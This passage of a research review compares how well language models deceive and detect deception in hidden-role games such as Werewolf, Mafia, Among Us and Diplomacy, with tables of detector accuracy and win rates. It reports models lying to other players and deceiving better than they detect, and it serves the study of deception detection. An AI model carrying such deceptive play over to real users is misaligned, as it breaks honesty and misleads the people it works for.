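- the edge, which is what Austria would gain from the attack if Italy agreed instead of following its own plan.

A small neural network combines these with the wording of the message. The first two rows below show the results Wongkamjan and colleagues report on 1,000 test messages, 80 of which were lies. The human figures come from players' suspicions in the original games.

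| Detector | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network with Cicero's estimates | 95% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt | 9.5% | 55% |
| Human players | 25% | 20% |

Someone who flagged messages at random would be right 8% of the time, so Llama was barely better than chance. The network was much more reliable, but it flagged only about 20 messages. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal that it could evaluate. On a larger collection of games, some of which included Cicero as a player, reviewers confirmed 73% of the deceptions it flagged. The method needs a program that can judge how good each move is, and no such program exists for most conversations.

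### Whether deception improves faster than detection

Agarwal and colleagues hypothesized that models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception, but they didn't compare different models, so their games can't test this. The most direct support comes from an earlier Among Us experiment by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), which, according to Milkowski and Weninger, found that models designed for reasoning were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception. The players who overlooked hidden goals in Fauchard's games also show that detection can be poor, but not that it is improving more slowly than deception.

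A much larger comparison found that models that played well as werewolves often played well as villagers too. In *Game Arena* (September 2026), Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues used 31,472 games of Werewolf between models available in February 2026 to estimate how much each model helped its team in each role. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best overall and helped their teams both as werewolves and as villagers, while GPT-5 mini hurt its team in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did badly as seers, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without attracting suspicion.

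These ratings only rank models at one point in time. If every model became a much better liar and a slightly better detector, the ranking could stay the same. A clearer sign that lying was improving faster than detection would be werewolves winning more often as newer models replaced all the players. In two similar versions of Werewolf, werewolves won less often in the later games. They won 70 of Agarwal's 100 games and villagers won 10, with no winner in the rest, whereas villagers won 71% of Fauchard's ordinary games seven months later. But Fauchard and colleagues excluded ordinary games in which the seer or doctor died on the first night, which favours the villagers, and the models and some rules also differed.

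The detection scores are no easier to compare. In November 2026, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. They gave five other models a few labelled examples and asked them to say whether the author of a single statement was a werewolf or a villager. Their scores look higher than those in some other experiments, but the tasks were different:

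| Experiment | What the detector had to do | Correct | Correct without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao and colleagues, model games | Name at least one of two mafiosi | 52% | 38% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Say whether a statement was deceptive | 52% | 69% |
| Cui and colleagues | Say whether a speaker was a werewolf | 61% to 70% | 50% |

Cui and colleagues never checked whether any statement was true. They report that a simple text classifier could tell werewolves from villagers with 88% accuracy, and villagers from loyal players with special roles with 90% accuracy. This is a reason not to treat such scores as lie detection, because the classifier may have recognised players' different jobs, whether or not they were lying.

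Newer projects treat the two skills separately. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) has one set of tasks for inferring hidden roles and another for influencing votes. *AVCORP* (2026) pairs labelled deceptive tactics with records of reasoning about other players' beliefs, to train detectors. Researchers could measure which skill is improving faster by giving the same separate tests to successive generations of models.

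### What failed detection says about complexity

These results don't test the theorems about hidden-role games. The efficient method for optimal play assumes private channels and may need cryptographic protocols, but villagers in these experiments can talk only in public.

Theory does provide a simple benchmark, though. Suppose the villagers in an eight-player game ignore all discussion, make no use of the seer or doctor, and vote out a random player every day. After the first night, five loyal players and two werewolves remain. If the villagers remove a werewolf, they go on to win with probability 7/15, and otherwise with probability 2/15. They therefore win with probability

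$$\frac27\times\frac7{15}+\frac57\times\frac2{15}=\frac8{35},$$

or about 23%. Agarwal's villagers won only 10% of their games, so unless they would have won most of the unfinished ones, they would have done better to ignore one another.

Such failures don't prove that detection is computationally hard. Ten players include only 45 possible pairs of mafiosi, and a program can consider every pair. It may lack the evidence to choose between them, but that evidence could come from sources besides the players' words. *Lies We Can See* (2026) notes that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso detected deception from the models' internal activity, which other players never see.

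In other cases, a detector misses lies even though the evidence is available. Llama did poorly at detecting lies in Diplomacy, but a detector that could evaluate moves identified some of them with very few false alarms.

The models' success at lying doesn't contradict hardness results either, because a werewolf's lie only has to fool the players in that game.

To learn about complexity, researchers would at least have to study how detection changes as games get larger. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes such a study of Mafia by Huang and Xiao. In groups of 8 to 46 players, models identified hidden adversaries better when everyone spoke simultaneously than when nobody spoke, but taking turns removed most of this advantage. With 70 players, models that read eight statements a day did worse than models that read none. This is a limit of particular models under particular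 rules, whereas a hardness theorem would have to cover every possible algorithm.
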